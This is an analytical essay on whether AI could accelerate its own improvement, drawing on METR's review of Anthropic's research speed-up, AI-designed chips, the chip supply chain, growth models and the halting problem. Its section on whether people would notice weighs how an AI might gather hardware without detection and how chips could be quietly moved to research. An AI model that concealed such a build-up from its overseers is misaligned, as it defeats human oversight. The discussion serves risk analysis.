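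Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In Forethought's version of the growth equation, 12 times the labour makes software progress only 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast if λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and labour has half the weight. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right.

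Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the figure could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

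Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

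Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

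Some researchers at other AI companies were less convinced. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports their complaints that the redactions weaken the study and that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown faster than its models' capabilities. The second complaint doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also buy chips to run agents and experiments. In the growth equation, a growing supply of chips can keep progress going even when β is greater than λ.

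METR's estimate is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI has had little effect on the pace of AI research, but it can't establish that the loop would sustain itself, because adding AI researchers raises the pace at any value of β, just as hiring more people would. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

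Even if the pace rose further, from twice the old rate to three or four times, part of the cause could be that AI was still taking over tasks from people. That source of acceleration ends once AI does all of the research. If a laboratory reached that point and its progress kept accelerating without faster growth in its supply of chips, that would be much better evidence that improvements in its algorithms were speeding up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

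## Using AI to design better chips

Simulated researchers with a fixed stock of chips can still get more computing out of it by writing faster programs, because few programs run at a chip's full speed. They can also design better chips. Both jobs are mostly computer work, but a faster program can reach every installed chip within days, while a better chip must first be manufactured.

### Faster programs for installed chips

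A kernel is a small program that does one of the heavy calculations in an AI model, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The chip puts a ceiling on its speed:

maximum speed = the smaller of P and B × I,

where P is the chip's peak number of operations per second, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I the number of operations the kernel does for each byte it reads. Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed, has a peak of 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). A kernel therefore needs about 870 operations per byte to reach the peak. With only 100 per byte, it can't get above 11% of the peak. A programmer can raise I by keeping data on the chip and reusing it, but no program can exceed P.

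AI can close much of the gap quickly. Infobae reports that in one test, AI raised the performance of an attention system, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, from 0.31% to 88.94% of Jalapeño's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold gain started from very inefficient code on a new chip, and further work on the same calculation could add only another 12%. Comparisons with experts' code are more informative. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written versions of selected parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions.

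Gains across a whole company have been much smaller. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. The system also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, by up to 32.5%.

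Programs that experts have tuned less probably leave more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

These gains come quickly because a computer can test a new kernel automatically, and the kernel's owner can then copy it to every chip of the same type. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But a program that already runs at 40% of its ceiling can become at most 2.5 times as fast. After that, researchers need an algorithm that does less calculation or a chip with a higher ceiling.

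### From architecture to circuits

Chip design starts with the architecture, which determines how the chip divides its space between calculation, memory and communication. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, and software turns the code into logic gates. The architecture of the Jalapeño chip took about seven months, including the time spent hiring the first staff. The circuits, layout and checking took another nine months, with much of the work overlapping.

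People still make the main architectural decisions in commercial chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Agents can make these decisions for small designs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the full layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The agent used a design kit made for universities rather than for a real factory.

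Two months later, a new version took on a harder job with less detailed instructions. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for a new method of compressing a language model's working memory. It chose the architecture itself and got the design working on a simulated reprogrammable chip. Nobody manufactured the design, and the agent's instructions excluded error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

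On production chips, the measured gains come mainly from redesigning small circuits. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its models' changes had shrunk the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector unit by 13% and its matrix unit by 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI also worked with the chip company AMD on parts of its next top graphics processor, improving a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14%. OpenAI described this as about a year's progress in under five months, and AMD has sent a design with some of the changes to be manufactured. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* cautions that the figures apply to individual blocks, so the whole processor won't be 14% faster.

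AI finds smaller improvements where engineers have already worked hardest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor should keep in its small, fast cache memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days the system beat the best previous rule by 5.3% on Google's workloads. On an older, heavily studied set of tests, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

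Newer models are better at designing chips. OpenAI had five models redesign two small open-source processors, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both. All five did better starting from written requirements than trying to improve the existing circuits. That could be partly because a new design could leave out features the speed tests didn't use.

### The dispute over Google's layouts

In layout, engineers decide where each circuit goes and how to wire the circuits together. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system for part of this job in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. The system learned by trial and error to place a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, and could place them in under six hours. The researchers reported that its layouts matched or beat human engineers' layouts on all the main measures. Google later named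 the method AlphaChip and used it for three generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

Other researchers doubted that Google's method was better than existing ones. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on open designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which to keep, often did better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the *Nature* paper had left out important details, including that the method used starting positions calculated by commercial software. Markov concluded that the method was slower than such software and produced worse layouts.

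Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the attempted reproduction had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips before it starts a new one. It had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, and had tested older kinds of chip. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again, let it stand and published an addendum in 2024.

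Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that the best alternative would have done worse with the same time and computing power. The attempted reproduction is weak evidence of how a fully pre-trained system would perform. An open test on modern designs could settle whether AlphaChip outperforms the alternatives, but companies keep such designs secret.

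Commercial layout tools also use AI. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 100 designs had gone into production with the help of Synopsys's DSO.ai, which searches for better design settings, and that customers cut power use by up to 25%. General-purpose language models are weaker at layout. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 of them on 353 layout tasks and found that they did much better on the concepts than on using the tools.

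### Checking a design before manufacture

According to Krishna and colleagues, over half the cost of developing a new chip often goes to verification, or checking that the design behaves correctly in every case. A chip company has to manufacture the chip again to correct an error found after release, whereas a software company can send out an update. The masks alone, which carry the patterns for each layer, cost over $30 million a set for the most advanced process.

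Agents can write tests, find the cause of a failure and correct the circuit. The accelerator agent caught an error in its own unit for calculating exponentials and replaced the formula. But simulating a chip is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Krishna and colleagues had few servers available, so they could test the full accelerator only on a text of 64 tokens. Extra agents would also have had to wait for simulations, much as AI researchers wait for experiments.

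AI has not replaced the final checks either. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says that because there was no real alternative, Jalapeño went through the standard commercial tools before tape-out, when the team sent the finished design to the factory.

### Masks, test chips and volume production

After tape-out, the factory makes the masks and uses them to build up the chip layer by layer. AI can help with the calculations behind this. Google DeepMind says that the chipmaking company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to get several times the speed from its lithography software, which simulates how the patterns will print. But the factory still has to build the layers in order, so adding designers can't get a batch finished much sooner. Jalapeño's first chips came back in May 2026, six months after tape-out, a period that includes mask-making,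 manufacture and packaging.

Engineers then test the real chips. AI helped Jalapeño's team write the test software and kernels, and three models that weren't part of the original plan were running fast within two months. The first version still needed changes, and in August *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reported that a revised version was already in the factory and would do about 25% more work per watt. OpenAI planned to install its first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026. Production is due to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output late that year. The number of chips the factories can deliver will depend on their capacity and on supplies of memory, packaging and power.

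### If design took no time

Jalapeño's schedule gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The last two rows include dates that were still only planned in August 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, circuits, layout and verification | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 |
| Masks, manufacture and packaging of the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| Testing, revision and first installation | May to December 2026 | 7 |
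| Increasing production | 2027 | 12 |

The first chips are installed 29 months after the start, and most of the others after about 41. If AI reduced the design time to zero, those figures would be 13 and 25 months. The cycle would be 2.2 times as fast to the first installation, but only 1.6 times as fast to volume production.

AI could also shorten the seven months of testing and revision, especially if better verification made a second version unnecessary. Removing the design stage would save more time on a more conventional project. Ho says design used to take 18 months to two years, while Jalapeño took nine months from the first circuit code to tape-out. He attributes the faster design partly to AI and partly to a talented team, which avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips on top of each other.

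A company can start its next design before the last one reaches the data centre, so new chips can appear more often than every 29 months. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out when Ho spoke, and its third was in development. But Ho doubts the company will keep up a nine-month pace, because replacing a fleet of chips for a 2% improvement isn't worthwhile, and larger improvements require new manufacturing technology.

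Even a much better chip takes time to make a difference. Hadshar and colleagues estimate that factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. If the new chips were twice as fast, total computing power would triple in that time. It would double with the old design, so the faster chips would make the total only 50% higher.

### The chip-technology loop

In the loop that Hadshar and colleagues call chip technology, AI does the research at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who then design still better chips and machines.

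Historically, each doubling of research effort on hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. At that rate, each new doubling needs only about 1.15 times (2^(1/5)) as much research effort as the last, compared with 1.8 times at Forethought's median estimate for software. The number of AI researchers, which can double with computing power, would therefore grow much faster than the research effort needed for each new doubling.

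The historical figure probably overstates what AI researchers could do alone, because it counts spending on laboratories and equipment as well as on people's thinking. Returns may also fall as chips approach physical limits. Hadshar and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself, or about 75% when combined with the software loop. They call these estimates very rough and don't account for obstacles such as regulation.

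They also expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to newer ones within a few companies, so there is less data to train on, and many experiments need real materials. Some improvements also take longer to put into use. A factory can start printing a new circuit design within weeks, but ASML has to build and install an improved printing machine before anyone can use it. The gains of 10% to 15% on individual circuits don't show that AI can do the slower work on materials and machines, which made much of the past progress possible.

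### How little energy an operation can use

In a data centre with a fixed power supply,

operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation.

Halving the energy per operation therefore doubles the computing power. Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computing, known as Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

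Dividing Jalapeño's rated power of 700 watts by its peak speed gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 18 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. If each erased 20, the gap would be a factor of about 900,000.

Hadshar and colleagues similarly estimate that chip technology could improve about a millionfold as it approaches Landauer's limit, but only about a hundredfold with the present kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go beyond that limit.

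OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt from Jalapeño as from Nvidia's Blackwell systems, partly because Jalapeño uses newer memory. If every generation of chips improved by that much, a hundredfold gain would still take about seven to eleven generations.

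## Making, buying and powering more chips

An AI system that changes its own code can test the new version minutes later, but it can't change its hardware that way. Accelerators, the chips that run AI models, come from a chain of firms on three continents, and each firm needs machines and materials from others. An AI company controls little of this chain beyond its own orders.

LaForge adds that an AI could hardly gather enough hardware for very fast self-improvement without people noticing and stepping in. It would have to choose between growing quickly and staying hidden, and LaForge thinks people could manage growth slow enough to hide. (LaForge's other argument, from Rice's theorem, concerns software.)

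### Printing the processor

The most advanced processors depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard machines. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would give about 85 and then 110. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts third-quarter sales at 17 machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. By October, ASML expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Some customers wanted to order for 2029 or even 2030, according to *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

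Chipmakers install these machines in factories called fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading accelerators. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, SemiWiki reports. Developing a new manufacturing process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

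TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, up from a planned $52 billion to $56 billion. It has nearly 20 fabs under construction, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that four or five was usual in the past. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometre, in 2027. New fabs for the previous process, 3-nanometre, should start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Even so, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

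Wei likes to say that there are "no shortcuts" in this business. This is not a neutral estimate, because he is partly addressing competitors, including Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build. TSMC's own plans look somewhat quicker. In October it announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, at most about 20 months later. TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand, and it already knew the process. But Musk's companies are now negotiating with TSMC about Terafab, and TSMC insists on operating any factory they share, which suggests that money alone is not enough to acquire the necessary skill.

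A chipmaker can also get more AI chips from its existing fabs. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process and moving work between production lines. It could also shift capacity from other products, but high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 68% of its revenue. Switching all other production, including smartphone chips, to that category would expand it by only about half.

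### Memory and packaging

A processor reads a model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The South Korean company SK hynix has almost half the market, according to Nomura figures in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), and Samsung and Micron supply most of the rest. Customers are asking SK hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest manufacturing processes are difficult and new plants are slow to build.

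SK hynix describes its output as "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A laboratory that suddenly wanted more memory could bid for some of the remaining capacity, but it would compete with companies that have already submitted their purchasing plans.

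Some of the delay comes from the caution of memory makers, which have suffered badly from past gluts. SK hynix's newest plant in operation, M15X, will reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The company is building the shells of its next fabs earlier than planned, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). A buyer willing to guarantee purchases could remove some of this delay, and the long-term agreements, which include deposits, already do so.

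Buyers can also use less memory in each accelerator. Some customers plan to use memory stacks of eight layers instead of 12, which SK hynix says lets them build more accelerators from a limited supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The number of accelerators can therefore grow faster than the supply of memory, but each one may hold less of a model.

The next step is to join the processors and memory in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large processor chips with eight stacks of memory, using a TSMC method called CoWoS. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) writes that equipment for the new lines takes at least seven to nine months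 to arrive. In July, Wei said that the packaging shortage was limiting customers' growth and welcomed a competing method as a way to relieve it.

Testing also slows production, because each testing machine gets through fewer of the newer accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that its successor, Rubin, could take seven times as long.

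The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that companies will ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need about 2.2 million packaging wafers that year, so one wafer yields roughly ten accelerators. At that rate, the capacity of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 is enough for about a million accelerators a month. Each wafer will probably yield fewer accelerators as packages get larger.

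### Buildings and electricity

The finished accelerators need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. If each one uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, one year's production of 26 million needs 39 gigawatts, about the output of 39 large nuclear reactors.

SK hynix expects the large cloud companies to more than double the power capacity they have secured in 2027, which would roughly keep up. But the companies may still have to wait for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and the agency thought about a fifth of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay.

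Companies can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. In 2024, Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, running gas turbines on the site while it waited for a larger grid connection. The turbines drew complaints about air pollution, but the project showed that a company can install chips on this scale within months once it has them.

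Local opposition can also block a site, and in November 2026 data centres were on the ballot in some US communities. A local vote binds only the community that holds it, so developers can still build elsewhere if they find another site with enough land and power.

So far TSMC doesn't regard power as the immediate limit. It sent teams to check the construction and electricity supply of American data centres, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage, and told investors in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC wants investors to believe that demand will last, but it would lose money if it built fabs for chips that nobody could power, so it has good reason to check carefully.

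### Whether people would notice, and what they would do

These checks support LaForge's claim that a large secret build-up would be difficult. Anyone who wanted a million new accelerators would have to compete with customers whose contracts run years ahead, and TSMC would want to know where the chips were going. Neighbours would also see the buildings and power lines.

But total capacity continues to rise even though companies announce their plans to investors and newspapers report them. LaForge imagined an AI gathering hardware for itself, whereas at present people gather it for AI systems because they expect to profit. Visible growth is easier to stop only if the people who notice it want to intervene and have the power to do so.

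It also provides little protection against the use of chips already running. A company can move chips from serving customers to research without buying anything, and outsiders might see only slower service or tighter usage limits.

### Four ways to get more chips

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a laboratory owns 1 million of the world's 26 million accelerators and uses 250,000 of its own for simulated researchers and their experiments. The additions DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would then double the world's stock in a year, which is about the recent rate of growth according to Hadshar and colleagues.

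The laboratory has four ways to give its research more computing power:

- **Reassigning its own chips.** It can move the other 750,000 to research within days. It can do this only once, and it gives up the income from its customers.
- **Renting.** It persuades other owners to let it use 1% of the world's accelerators. This could take weeks, and whoever was using them has to stop.
- **Buying from current output.** It gets the same share of new chips as it has of existing ones, about 4%, so its own stock doubles in the first year.
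- **Building factories.** It pays for the fabs, memory plants and packaging lines to make 4 million accelerators a year. By Wei's figures, they reach full output after three to five years.

| Route | Extra research chips after one month | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning | 750,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| Renting | 280,000 | 520,000 | 2.6 to 8.3 million |
| Buying | 60,000 | 1 million | 9 to 31 million |
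| Building | 0 | 0 | 4 to 10 million |

The lower five-year figures for renting and buying assume that production of accelerators grows by 30% a year after 2027, the same growth ASML plans for its machines. The higher figures assume that the world's stock of accelerators keeps doubling every year. The range for factories depends on whether they take three or five years to reach full output, with production rising steadily once they open. The table does not account for chips wearing out or for improvements in chip design.

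If the laboratory used the first three routes together, it would have about five times as many research chips after a month and ten times as many after a year. Most of the first month's gain would come from reassignment.

The higher five-year figures are doubtful because they would require so much power. If the world's stock doubled five times, there would be 832 million accelerators. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need about 1,250 gigawatts, more than a third of the electricity the world uses now. With 30% growth there would be 261 million, needing about 390 gigawatts, still several times what all data centres used in 2024.

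### What AI spending already pays for

Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, gave an early reply to the hardware objection. If the first AI able to improve its own design needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. Loosemore thought this would slow only the early stage, because hardware would become cheaper, allowing more copies of the AI, and the copies would help design faster hardware.

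Loosemore expected heavy investment once human-level AI was close, but described funding at the time as noticeably weak. That investment has since arrived, and chip production has grown with it. The machine in the Llama thought experiment has 16 accelerators, so the 26 million forecast for 2027 would be enough for 1.6 million such machines.

Chip suppliers earn enough to fund much of the expansion themselves. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, and analysts expect it to invest $75 billion or more in 2027. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and plans to spend considerably more on new capacity next year.

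AI services are less certain to earn enough to keep paying for the chips. The cloud companies also draw on profits from older businesses, and some AI companies rely on investors. SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged that large customers were looking more closely at the returns on their projects. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI laboratories slowed the development of new models.

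Extra spending also takes time to produce more chips. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. It has reportedly stopped negotiating discounts on this year's orders because on-time delivery matters more than price. A richer buyer can get its machines before a poorer one, but total output rises only when the equipment suppliers expand.

### How AI could get more from a factory

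A factory's output is

working chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield,

where yield is the share of chips that work. AI could raise all three, but yield cannot exceed 100%. If a factory's yield is already 80%, removing every defect would raise its output by only 25%. There is more to gain while a factory is new, when engineers are still finding the causes of defects. If AI cut a two-year ramp-up to six months, a fab that would have taken five years to reach full production would take three and a half.

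AI could also help existing machines process more wafers. ASML already sells upgrades that do this, and they reach customers sooner than new machines, which need new buildings. But a machine can only go so much faster, and improving one stage of production helps little if the next is already at capacity. For example, TSMC could print more processors in 2026 and still lack the packaging capacity to turn them into accelerators.

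### When robots build the factories

Hadshar and colleagues describe a "chip production" loop in which AI and robots also take over all the physical work: mining the raw materials, transporting them, and building and running the factories. More chips then allow more and better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories.

Hadshar and colleagues argue that this loop would probably accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, which by itself would give steady exponential growth. If the robots also get better at the work, each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarce minerals could slow this growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. They put the chance that the loop would accelerate at about 80% by itself, or 90% in combination with better software and chip technology. These estimates,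 like those for the other loops, are rough, and they apply only once robots can do all the work. Hadshar and colleagues expect that to happen after AI has taken over software and chip research, because robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

An industry can accelerate and still be slow for a long time. Suppose that each year it starts building new capacity equal to r times its present size, and that this capacity takes L years to begin producing. Its growth rate g then settles at the value that satisfies

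g = r × e^(−g × L),

and its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. The exponential term appears because today's new factories were started L years ago, when the industry was smaller and could build less.

| New capacity started each year (r) | Construction delay (L) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times present size | None | 8 months |
| 1 times | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1 times | 1 year | 15 months |
| 1 times | 3 years | 24 months |
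| 10 times | 3 years | 10 months |

With a three-year delay, robots that build ten times as much each year reduce the doubling time from two years to ten months. Cutting the delay to three months has the same effect without extra robots. An AI that wanted the industry to grow quickly would therefore gain a lot from faster construction as well as from a larger workforce.

Hadshar and colleagues also consider how fast such growth could get. A fruit fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling the number of brains roughly once a day. This shows that matter can organise itself into computing machinery very quickly. Hadshar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show a factory could make general-purpose chips that fast, since nobody can load new software into a fly's brain, and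 today's chips require extreme purity and precision. But they think it would be surprising if evolution had found the fastest possible method.

They conclude that effective compute from all sources could conceivably double every day or so, 100 times as fast as in recent years, though this is a theoretical limit and not a forecast. In one scenario they consider plausible, delays at first hold progress to about the pace of 2020 to 2024, and it then speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. They now think it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, because a laboratory has limited chips and needs months to train each new model.

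They estimate that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and by a further factor of a billion using all the sun's output. The 100,000-fold increase is nearly 17 doublings, which would take about 33 years if production doubled every two years, or 14 years if it doubled every ten months.

Hadshar and colleagues expect AI to take over the quick parts of the chain first and the resulting progress to help shorten the slow ones, so they don't expect the slowest parts to determine the overall pace. This argument is more convincing for research than for production. A laboratory waiting for a new lithography machine can improve its chip designs in the meantime, but a factory with twice as many processors can't make twice as many complete accelerators without more memory. Smaller memory stacks help only up to a point.

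### Which delays more intelligence could shorten

Loosemore compares some research to pregnancy, which nine women can't complete in one month, but argues that it is hard to know in advance which delays can't be shortened. Waiting for a silicon crystal to grow looks unavoidable, for example, yet a clever researcher might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker experiment. That wouldn't help a chip factory, which needs the crystal itself and not just information about it.

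The easiest delays to shorten are those caused mainly by work that requires thinking and coordination, such as designing chips, scheduling, finding the causes of defects and working out which old equipment a new process can use. Better forecasts of demand could also persuade suppliers to expand sooner. For example, SK hynix could equip its new clean rooms earlier if it were confident that customers would still want the memory when it was ready.

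Construction and installing equipment take labour as well as planning. AI could already help managers avoid idle time and mistakes, and robots could eventually add labour around the clock. But factories would have to make those robots, so at first they would compete with other products for parts and machines.

More thinking does little to speed up steps that have to happen in a fixed order. A fab builds a chip layer by layer, concrete has to harden, and tests have to run long enough to reveal faults. An AI might invent a process with fewer layers or a quicker test, but engineers would still have to try it out and install the equipment before it saved any time. To build a new lithography machine, they might first need new machines to make its parts.

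Adding hardware can also require the consent of governments, utilities and voters. An AI could help a developer win that consent by finding a less contentious site, reducing a data centre's water use or offering residents lower electricity bills. It could prepare a planning application in an hour, but the council might still take months to decide, and voters could reject the project.

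## The halting problem and the proof that no general test of improvement exists

An AI that can't get more chips can still rewrite its software, but it needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. According to the halting objection, no program can do this in general. The mathematics is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than critics often draw.

### Why no program can decide halting

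Some programs stop and others run forever, and for some it is very hard to tell which. For example, a program could try every combination of whole numbers in turn and stop if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. For more than 350 years, nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop. Wiles's proof of the theorem established that it wouldn't.

Running a program doesn't always answer the question. If it stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never. A solution to the halting problem would be a single program that always gives the right answer, for every program and every input, after a finite time. A simplified version of Turing's argument shows in four steps that no such program exists:

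1. Suppose somebody has written one and called it H. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build another program, D, whose input is the text of a program P. D runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
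3. Run D on its own text. D now uses H to find out what D does with D's text as input, which is exactly what D is doing.
4. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't be the program that step 1 described.

There is nothing suspicious about giving a program its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

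The proof shows that any proposed H fails on at least one program, but there is no single program on which every H fails. One trivial H always outputs "stops" and another always outputs "runs forever", so for any given program one of them is right. A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases and a single method has to get all of them right.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of behaviour, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input, counting "never finishes" as a possible result. One example is whether a program squares any number it receives. Speed and having fewer than 1,000 lines are not properties of behaviour in this sense, because programs that differ in speed or length can give the same outputs.

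Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a program could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, we could write a program T that takes a number n, runs P on x, ignores the result and then outputs n². T squares every number if P stops on x, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. Testing whether T is a squaring program would therefore tell us whether P stops on x, which would solve the halting problem.

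If "does better AI research than the current version" is a property of behaviour, Rice's theorem applies to it too.

### From the theorem to slow self-improvement

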